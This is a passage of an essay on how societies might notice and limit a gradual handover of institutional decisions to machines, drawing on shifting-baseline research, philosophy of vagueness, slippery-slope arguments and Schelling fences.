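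Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that makes a similar mistake. For each year, it calculates the probability that the data before and after that year come from different distributions. Temperatures vary a lot from one winter to the next, so the model can treat much of a slow rise as ordinary variation. A freezing record contains only a yes or no for each winter, and a slow change in how often it freezes looks more like a break at a particular date. However, the model compares possible breaks only with each other, not with a steady trend.

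Emotion may also have contributed, since a lake without skaters is sadder than a line on a graph. In another experiment with 200 people, the researchers replaced the labels "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F". The more emotional freezing labels made some difference when the trend was unclear but not when it was obvious.

These results make it harder to identify the threshold of catastrophe. A graph of the hundred-step series could record only whether people overruled at least one major decision by a machine each year. Such a graph would probably alarm viewers more than a graph of average human control. It might also convince them that everything changed around step 60, even if nothing special happened then. A yes-or-no record can make people take a loss seriously, but their impression of a sharp break is poor evidence that one occurred.

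We also cannot tell which group judged better, because there is no correct rating for the impact of climate change on an imaginary town. Participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, so the experiments do not test whether yes-or-no records would stop people getting used to a change as they lived through it. Liu and colleagues leave this for future research.

### Shifting baselines between generations

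A standard can also shift without anyone changing their mind. In "Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries" (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation begins work, and the smaller stocks become its baseline. If stocks fall by 20% in each of five generations, about two thirds of the fish disappear, although each generation sees only a 20% decline from its own baseline.

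At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach seines, a type of net, recognised that people had overfished one species of shark, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners believed that the shark was naturally rare there.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024) is the most systematic test. Soga and Gaston reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages perceived the environment. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. The proportion was highest for fisheries and other natural resources (22 of 23) and lower for climate change (24 of 31).

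This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it does not show how large the shift usually is. Soga and Gaston counted results by their direction, ignoring size and statistical significance, because the studies were too different to combine in any other way. The average study scored only 2 out of 5 for quality. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups never published their results.

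Many of the studies are also hard to interpret. A woman of seventy may report a greater decline in rainfall than her grandson does because she has lived through more of it, even if they have the same standard. To show that his baseline is lower, researchers would have to ask what he regards as normal or healthy, which Soga and Gaston recognise as the more direct approach. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, so researchers need independent records of what changed.

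Some studies have found little or no shift. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* reviewed 84 articles on people's knowledge of plants. It found some evidence of shifting baselines in 54% of them, most of it anecdotal, and none in 37%.

Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, interviewed 218 adults in two Brazilian communities, one beside a degraded forest and one beside a protected forest. They asked whether ten medicinal plants had become more or less common since each person's childhood or first contact with them. Perceptions of change were fairly stable across age groups, although the researchers had expected a wider gap between young and old near the degraded forest. The study covered only two communities, so it cannot settle much. The researchers suggest that older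 people can help the young to recognise changes by telling them what the forest used to be like. They found that this exchange of knowledge was potentially more resilient beside the protected forest.

Generational shifts seem especially relevant to slow replacement, because most people at step 60 would never have experienced step 0. But they could have far better records than a fishing village has, including films, laws and statistics from the time of human control. If their society still forgot what that control had been like, it would have failed in a different way from fishermen who had no catch records.

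### Correction or error

None of these studies is about losing humanity or control over institutions. People who stop noticing warm winters might still notice that they could no longer remove a government. Even if their standards did change, the new ones might be better. Levari and colleagues note that in 1960 a dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, whereas the concept can now include asking people where they are from. Some people see such changes as political correctness and others as moral progress, and the researchers take no side.

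"Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment" points out that some standards should move. If a shop has no yellow bananas, it makes sense to count a speckled one as ripe. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has become rare. The standard for "catastrophe" seems to be one that should stay fixed, like the standard for "assault". Step 60 of a gradual replacement does not become acceptable just because step 80 would be worse, although someone who can no longer get back to step 0 may sensibly settle for step 60.

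Even a fixed standard can need correcting when people learn something. One test of whether they have learned, which also applies to later approval of a change, is whether they would have reacted differently to something worse. Patients who stop fearing that machines will miss tumours have probably learned from the results if less accurate machines would have kept them afraid, but have just got used to the machines if their fear would have faded anyway.

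Another test would be to show one group descriptions of the hundred steps from first to last, and another group the same descriptions from last to first. If the first group accepts step 50 and the second is appalled by it, at least part of the difference comes from what each group saw beforehand. A contextualist about vagueness might say that both groups speak truly, but the groups would still need to decide whether to stop at step 50. If both groups then study all the steps side by side and agree on a new standard, that standard is more likely to be a correction, though they could still share a bias.

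It also helps to check whether the original harm is still there. Moore and colleagues found that extreme temperatures continued to lower people's mood after people had stopped commenting on them. Mood is a reasonable test of harm from bad weather, but a poor one for the comfortable dependants, who may be cheerful. If the worry was that people could not reverse the machines' decisions, the test is whether they now can. Whether their contentment should count for anything is a separate question.

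None of these tests depends on the oldest standard being the best. Moore and colleagues used 1981–1990 as their reference period because their temperature data began in 1981, but the climate had already warmed by then. The oldest fishermen at Arraial do Cabo may have started work after earlier generations had removed many sharks. A judge at step 0 has likewise had a lifetime to get used to whatever is wrong at that step.

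Records can correct some shifted standards but not all of them. A young fisherman who thinks the sharks were always rare has made a factual mistake, which old catch records could show him. He might then agree that the sea has lost something. But he might also say he prefers it with fewer sharks, and then he and the older men would disagree about what kind of sea is worth having.

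## Choosing and holding a line when none is given

People may know that their standards have shifted and agree about everything that has changed, but still have to vote on the next step. A bill passes or fails even if it leads to a borderline case. Suppose again that there are thirty admissible lines, which put the first catastrophic step anywhere from 31 to 60.

### Three rules for a borderline choice

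Society is at step 30, and its parliament is considering a package of reforms that leads straight to step 42. The package brings benefits worth 5 points, but it also does harm worth 100 points if step 42 is a catastrophe. Step 42 is a catastrophe on twelve of the thirty lines (40%), so the package is worth −95 on those lines and +5 on the other eighteen.

A cautious rule forbids the package because it leads to a catastrophe on at least one admissible line. A permissive rule allows it because it is harmless on at least one. A weighting rule treats the share of lines as if it were a probability:

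0.4 × (−95) + 0.6 × 5 = −35

Under the weighting rule, parliament should reject the package. With these stakes, it should accept a package only if the result is a catastrophe on fewer than 5% of the lines, which would allow a move to step 31 but no further. If the harm were worth 10 points instead of 100, the package would score +1 and parliament should accept it. The verdicts of the cautious and permissive rules don't depend on the size of the harm.

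All this assumes that it matters a great deal which side of the line step 42 falls on. If value declines a little at each step, parliament can compare the benefits with the harm directly, without needing a rule about lines.

The cautious rule can be very demanding. Dougherty (2013) suggests in *Vague Value* that you may save a friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of very many, and that thirteen might be a borderline number. If it is, a cautious person would have to save the thirteen strangers and let the friend die.

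It can also forbid every option. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams (2017) describes a voter who remembers exactly what he said to Mary at a party. His words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so whether he promised to vote for her is a borderline case. He ought to vote for Mary if he promised, and otherwise for her rival Fred, who has much better policies. Each vote is wrong on some admissible line, and so is staying at home. Parliament is in the same position if, on the lines where step 42 is harmless, it has a duty to provide the benefits.

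Williams defends a version of the permissive rule, on which a choice is permissible unless it is determinately wrong. He argues that nobody could condemn the choice while staying neutral. A critic who says that parliament did wrong by moving to step 42 has to claim that step 42 is a catastrophe, and has no better grounds for that claim than parliament had for denying it.

The permissive rule seems too lenient when one option is clearly acceptable. In Williams's example, someone has promised to bring a bower bird something blue and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The rule allows either, but surely the person should take the spoon. Williams replies that a good moral agent avoids relying on an arbitrary judgement where possible, and only the spoon would reliably keep the promise. If parliament may clearly stay at step 30, the same reasoning favours staying there.

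### Why shares of lines may not be probabilities

The weighting rule takes account of the stakes, but it is controversial whether the lines have weights. Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) describes Alpha, a man who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If Alpha refuses, he can spend the money on a final party. Investing is worth +100 if Omega is Alpha and −100 if not, while refusing is worth +10 if Omega is Alpha and −90 if not.

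If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. But we can suppose that Alpha already knows what the Cabinet will do to every particle of his body. He then has no further outcome to be 50% confident about, so it is unclear why he should average the two columns. People at step 30 would face a similar problem if they were saving for the population of step 45 and it was indeterminate whether that population was still humanity.

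Epistemicists think a hidden fact settles every borderline case, so they can treat the 40% as an ordinary probability that step 42 lies beyond the true line. Other philosophers need another justification for the number. Williams uses an argument from Ruth Chang to show that weighting can give the wrong result. A donor with a bag of goods cannot say whether giving it to a homeless charity or an arts charity would do more good. If the two options had exactly equal expected values, adding a penny to one would settle the matter, but in fact the donor would remain just as torn.

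The result also depends on how we count the lines. If we divided each step from 31 to 42 in two, there would be 24 lines in that stretch and 18 after it, and step 42 would be a catastrophe on 57% of all the lines, even though nothing in the world had changed. Someone who uses weights has to explain why one way of counting is better than another.

Williams argues that instead of averaging, Alpha should choose at random which line to act on, giving each option a chance equal to the share of lines that favour it. This method also needs weights, but it uses them to set the chance of each choice rather than to calculate a compromise, and it rules compromises out. Williams's example is a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive, or no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead. A cheap and mediocre treatment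 might be a sensible hedge if the doctors were merely uncertain whether the patient was alive. On Williams's account they must not give it, because it is not the best option on any line.

Parliament could face a similar choice about a safeguard at step 42. Suppose a full safeguard means giving up 40 points and prevents all of the harm, while a partial one means giving up 10 and prevents half.

| Option | If step 42 is harmless | If step 42 is a catastrophe | Weighted at 40% |
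|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | −100 | −40 |
| Partial safeguard | −10 | −60 | −30 |
| Full safeguard | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The weighting rule favours the partial safeguard. Williams's account requires parliament to choose one of the extremes, even though the partial safeguard avoids the worst result of each. This is a strong reason to doubt his account as a guide to public decisions. People who disagree about where to draw a line can often agree on a partial safeguard, and it seems wrong to forbid them from adopting it just because they disagree about a vague word.

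### Choices that bind later choices

The permissive rule has another problem if people apply it to each choice separately. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half his money. If Omega is not Alpha, this is a good offer, so the rule allows Alpha to accept it. But he could have kept all his money by not investing. Williams calculates that Alpha ends up 5 points worse off than if he had not invested, whether or not he is Omega.

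Parliaments can waste resources in the same way. One parliament might spend 3 points closing courts that have human judges because it considers step 42 acceptable, and the next might spend 3 points reopening them because it disagrees. If nothing else changed in between, society has lost 6 points wherever the line is drawn.

Williams's remedy is for each choice to rule out the lines that conflict with it. Once parliament has accepted step 42 as harmless, it should stop acting on the twelve lines under which that step is a catastrophe. If it then refuses step 43 as catastrophic, only one line remains, and parliament should keep to that line in future.

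This prevents waste but does little to stop a gradual slide. Suppose parliament considers steps 31 to 60 one at a time, and each acceptance rules out the strictest remaining line. It has a 29 in 30 chance of accepting step 31. If it accepts every step through 49, eleven lines remain, and it has a 10 in 11 chance of accepting step 50. The chance of getting that far is only 11 in 30, but if parliament does, the stricter lines it has ruled out no longer restrain it. Someone who wants consistency to protect humanity has to choose the line before the series begins.

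The philosopher Adam Elga raised a difficulty about postponing a choice. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before answering the broker. Waiting has no drawback, yet Williams's rule seems to imply that he should refuse. If Omega is Alpha, investing now is worth 100, while waiting is worth only 56, because Alpha has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly later. If Omega is not Alpha, waiting is again worse than the best immediate choice. Williams answers that, when assessing each line, Alpha can assume he will act on that line later, which makes waiting better on both lines.

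In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She denies that any norms of rationality are essentially about how a person's attitudes or choices at different times fit together. If she is right, a parliament is not irrational merely because it reverses itself. But it can have a good reason to keep its earlier choice, such as the cost of closing and reopening the courts.

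### What an arbitrary line is good for

People can choose a line without discovering where catastrophe begins. Chang believes that people can settle by arbitrary stipulation whether a vague word applies to a borderline case. Zeller argues in *Against Metaphysics by Fiat* that they cannot, because vague cases involve competing similarities. Step 42 resembles the harmless stages in some ways and the catastrophic ones in others, and a vote would not change that.

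A parliament can accept this and still have good reasons to choose an exact line. Suppose ten countries are each willing to stop automating their governments if the others stop, but they favour different stopping points between steps 40 and 50. Any of these points might be better for all ten than continuing to step 100 while they argue. Once they agree on step 45, each can check whether the others are keeping to it. Hospitals and power companies can also plan, because they know which human skills they will need.

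An exact line can also be easier to defend if it is simple. Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In the series, "no machine may sentence a person to prison" would probably be easier to defend than "machines may make 41% of judicial decisions", because a campaigner for 42% could ask why one percentage point matters. But the most recognisable line may be far from the best one, and people then have to decide how much they are willing to lose for clarity.

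The voting age is a workable line even though nobody thinks it is the only correct one. Most countries let people vote at 18, while Austria lowered the age to 16 in 2007. Either age gives the vote to some immature people and denies it to some mature ones, but a person's age is hard for officials to manipulate. Testing each person's judgement, which might seem fairer, would give officials power over who can vote. In the American South, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

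A law with an exact line can still be arbitrary. Asgeirsson discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring cases "within a reasonable time". A court may try one borderline defendant and release another whose case differs by only a day. An exact deadline would be more predictable, but Endicott argues that precision can also be arbitrary if it ignores the reasons for the law. For example, a 180-day deadline might free a defendant who had caused the delay himself.

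Conservationists face a similar problem when they classify species. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses several criteria for extinction risk, one of which is population decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A decline of at least 30% makes a species Vulnerable, 50% makes it Endangered and 80% makes it Critically Endangered. If the causes of a past decline are clearly reversible, understood and no longer operating, the cutoffs rise to 50%, 70% and 90%.

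A species that has declined by 49% is hardly safer than one that has declined by 51%. In 2000, Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman proposed fuzzy categories, to which a species can belong by degrees. Suppose, for example, that membership in Endangered rises steadily from 0 at a 45% decline to 1 at 55%. The two species would have memberships of 0.4 and 0.6, instead of falling into separate categories.

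Degrees of membership are useful when the response can also vary by degrees. A conservation fund could give the second species slightly more money than the first. A hunting ban is harder to divide, so a government would have to decide what degree of membership was enough to justify one. It would also have to assign the 45% and 55% in the example. Fuzzy categories therefore reduce the effect of small differences but don't remove the need for a decision.

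The length of the period matters as much as the percentage. If a short-lived species declines by 25% every ten years, it never meets the 30% cutoff, although about 76% of the population disappears within fifty years. (It might still qualify under the Red List's other criteria, such as small population size.) For the same reason, a limit on replacement has to be measured from step 0.

### When a slope is slippery

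Drawing a line is also a common answer to people who oppose the first step. In "Which Slopes Are Slippery?" (1985), Bernard Williams distinguishes two arguments they might use against starting. The horrible-result argument is that starting will lead somewhere terrible, and the arbitrary-result argument is that there will be no non-arbitrary place to stop.

The second argument is weak if there is good reason to draw a line somewhere. A country that needs a voting age still needs one even if nobody can prove that 18 is better than 17. Bernard Williams separates reasonable distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, from effective ones, which people can defend in practice. Step 42 may differ from step 60 in an important way, but a line between them will not be effective if voters cannot see the difference when it matters. An arbitrary line may be effective if everyone knows where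 it is.

The horrible-result argument rests on a prediction. In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes several ways in which an early step can make later ones more likely, most of which have plausible counterparts in a process of replacement:

- **Lower costs.** A city that installs cameras to catch speeding drivers can later add face recognition cheaply. A ministry that has put its records into a machine-readable form can likewise hand over its decisions at little extra cost.
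- **Changed attitudes.** Some people infer from the existence of a law that what it allows is acceptable. If machines already decide parking appeals, letting them decide evictions may seem less strange.
- **Tolerance of small changes.** Voters may not think a minor extension is worth opposing, and may pay attention only to large ones.
- **Shifts in political power.** The first step may enrich or enfranchise people who want the second, such as the companies that supply the machines.
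- **Preferences with two peaks.** Some people prefer either extreme to a compromise. They might want human judges for everyone, but if poor defendants already have machine judges, they may think it fairer for rich defendants to have them too.

These mechanisms do not make the later steps certain. A first step can also satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more, or provoke resistance, as Jedlička expects automation to do. Finding a mechanism is therefore not enough to show that the slope is too dangerous, because the size of its effect also matters. Suppose step 10 brings benefits worth 5 points, and reaching step 60 would do 100 points of harm. If taking step 10 raises the chance of reaching step 60 from 10% to 20%, it adds 10 points of expected harm and people should refuse it. If it raises the chance only to 13%, it adds 3 points and they should accept it.

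### Gandhi and the pills

Some slopes are slippery because the early steps change the people who decide about the later ones. In "Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes" (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered a second pill, and after enough pills he would not mind becoming a murderer.

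Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit in advance, such as 95% of his original reluctance, and arrange a penalty for going below it. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after Schelling's work on points that people can settle on without communicating. The number 95 need not be special, as long as Gandhi treats it as fixed.

A simple model shows why Gandhi should make a binding vow early. Suppose his reluctance starts at 100 points and each pill removes one. At every stage, he thinks the money is worth a further loss of up to 5 points. At 100 he wants to stop at 95, but once he reaches 95 he wants to stop at 90. If he considers only the next pill each time, he will go to 0. If he makes a binding vow before the first pill, he will stop at 95. If he waits until he has taken twenty pills, he will be at 80 and will vow to stop at 75.

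Quinn's self-torturer also does better with a plan, but his values, unlike Gandhi's, need not change. In the middle of the series he still hates agony as much as he did at the start. The later Gandhi finds his resolution hard to keep and also no longer sees why he made it.

Yet Gandhi needs no vow or penalty to make him stop if every version of him can predict what the later versions will do. A Gandhi with 5 points or fewer will take all the remaining pills. At 6 points he will refuse, because one more pill would lead him to 0, a loss of 6. The versions with 7 to 11 points can therefore take pills knowing that they will stop at 6. At 12 he will refuse again, because another pill would lead him to 6. The same reasoning gives a stopping place at every multiple of 6, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96.

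This requires more foresight than real people have. A later Gandhi might misjudge how the next one will choose, and real preferences do not have exact limits of 5 points. Still, it shows that changing values do not always lead to the worst outcome. The danger is greatest when people's values change and they do not expect further change.

Alexander's argument also fails if the steps do not affect anyone's willingness to stop. If a pill only made Gandhi slightly shorter, taking it would not make him more willing to take the next one. Committing to a limit early is also a mistake if the change is an improvement. If the pills reduced prejudice instead of reluctance to kill, a prejudiced man might vow to keep 95% of his prejudice, and his later self would be right to regret the vow. Someone who sets a limit for future generations has to consider that they may understand something she does not.

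A society also has no trusted friend to enforce its vow. A parliament can often repeal what an earlier one enacted. The earlier parliament can make repeal harder by requiring a large majority, signing a treaty or keeping manual controls in working order, but none of these methods is secure if later officials can redefine the limit. For example, a rule that a human must approve every eviction gives little protection if officials can count one signature on a list of five hundred names as approval.

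### A fixed line or a test of reversibility

Where a fixed line falls may have little to do with what makes the later steps dangerous. People could instead test each step, for example by refusing any change they could not undo within five years. This rule would allow machines to schedule trains if staff could still do it, but would forbid a much smaller change that closed the last school training those staff.

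The test has to apply to the whole series of steps. Suppose there are a hundred steps, and people have a 99% chance of being able to undo each one, independent of the others. A rule that requires a 95% chance of undoing the next step would allow all hundred. But people would have only a 67% chance of being able to undo all of the first forty steps, and a 37% chance for all hundred. A rule that requires a 95% chance of getting back to the starting point would stop them after step 5.

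Requiring that people be able to undo everything may be too strict. They might only want to keep the power to remove a government, switch off a system or grow enough food without machines. They could check that they still had these powers by using them regularly. For example, a hospital could run without its diagnostic machines for a week each year. This would be expensive and might harm some patients, but it would give better evidence than an unused manual.

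A test of reversibility does not avoid vagueness, because "reversible" is as vague as "realistically possible" was for the point of no return. A change may count as reversible if undoing it would cost 1% of national income but not, in practice, if it would cost 50%. People who benefit from the change will say that it can still be undone, and they may be the only ones with enough expertise to check. A fixed line is easier for outsiders to monitor. A parliament might therefore use both, with a fixed limit on the share of decisions that machines may make and a lower limit where it cannot show that people could take those decisions back. The Red List does something similar, since a smaller decline is enough to list a species as threatened when the causes have not clearly ended.

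Keeping a change reversible is most valuable when people expect to learn something from it. Engineers can use a trial, for example, to find out whether automated hospitals make fatal mistakes. But if no further fact would settle whether step 42 is a catastrophe, a trial cannot settle it either. People may still learn what life at step 42 is like, and they may find that they care less than they expected about whether to call it a "catastrophe", although they may simply have adapted to it.

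### The cost of stopping too soon

A line cannot protect people without also preventing some good changes. Suppose that in every thousand screenings, machines find one cancer that doctors would have missed, and a country carries out two million screenings a year. If it delays the machines for ten years, doctors will miss 20,000 cancers that machines would have found. The patients will not know that the line harmed them, so they are unlikely to campaign against it.

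We can compare this kind of loss with the danger of going too far by using the earlier model, in which benefits peak at step 40. Life is 40 points better at step 40 than at step 0, and 30 points better at both step 20 and step 60. Stopping twenty steps too early or too late therefore leaves people 10 points worse off than they would be at the peak. But people at step 20 may be able to continue later, while people at step 60 may be unable to go back.

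How early they should stop depends on how well they can hold a later line. Suppose that a line at step 20 would certainly hold. If they aim for step 40 instead, there is some chance, *p*, that they will slide to step 100, where life is 50 points worse than at the start. Aiming for step 40 is then worth

40 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 40 − 90*p*

This is better than the 30 points available at step 20 only if *p* is less than about 11%. If the slide ended at step 80, where life is as good as at the start, people could accept a risk of up to 25%.

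These figures treat the line at step 20 as permanent. If people could hold it for thirty years while building stronger safeguards, they might later reach step 40 with a much smaller risk. If the points measure how good each year is, they would lose 10 points a year in the meantime. But a temporary line can become permanent because politicians fear the blame for moving it, or because a profession depends on it for jobs.

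A parliament could reduce both risks by making the line hard but not impossible to move. For example, it might require two votes ten years apart, with an election between them and a public comparison with step 0 before each. This would give people time to notice that they had merely got used to a loss. But a patient who needed a treatment beyond the line might have to wait at least ten years for it, even if nearly everyone already agreed that the line was in the wrong place.
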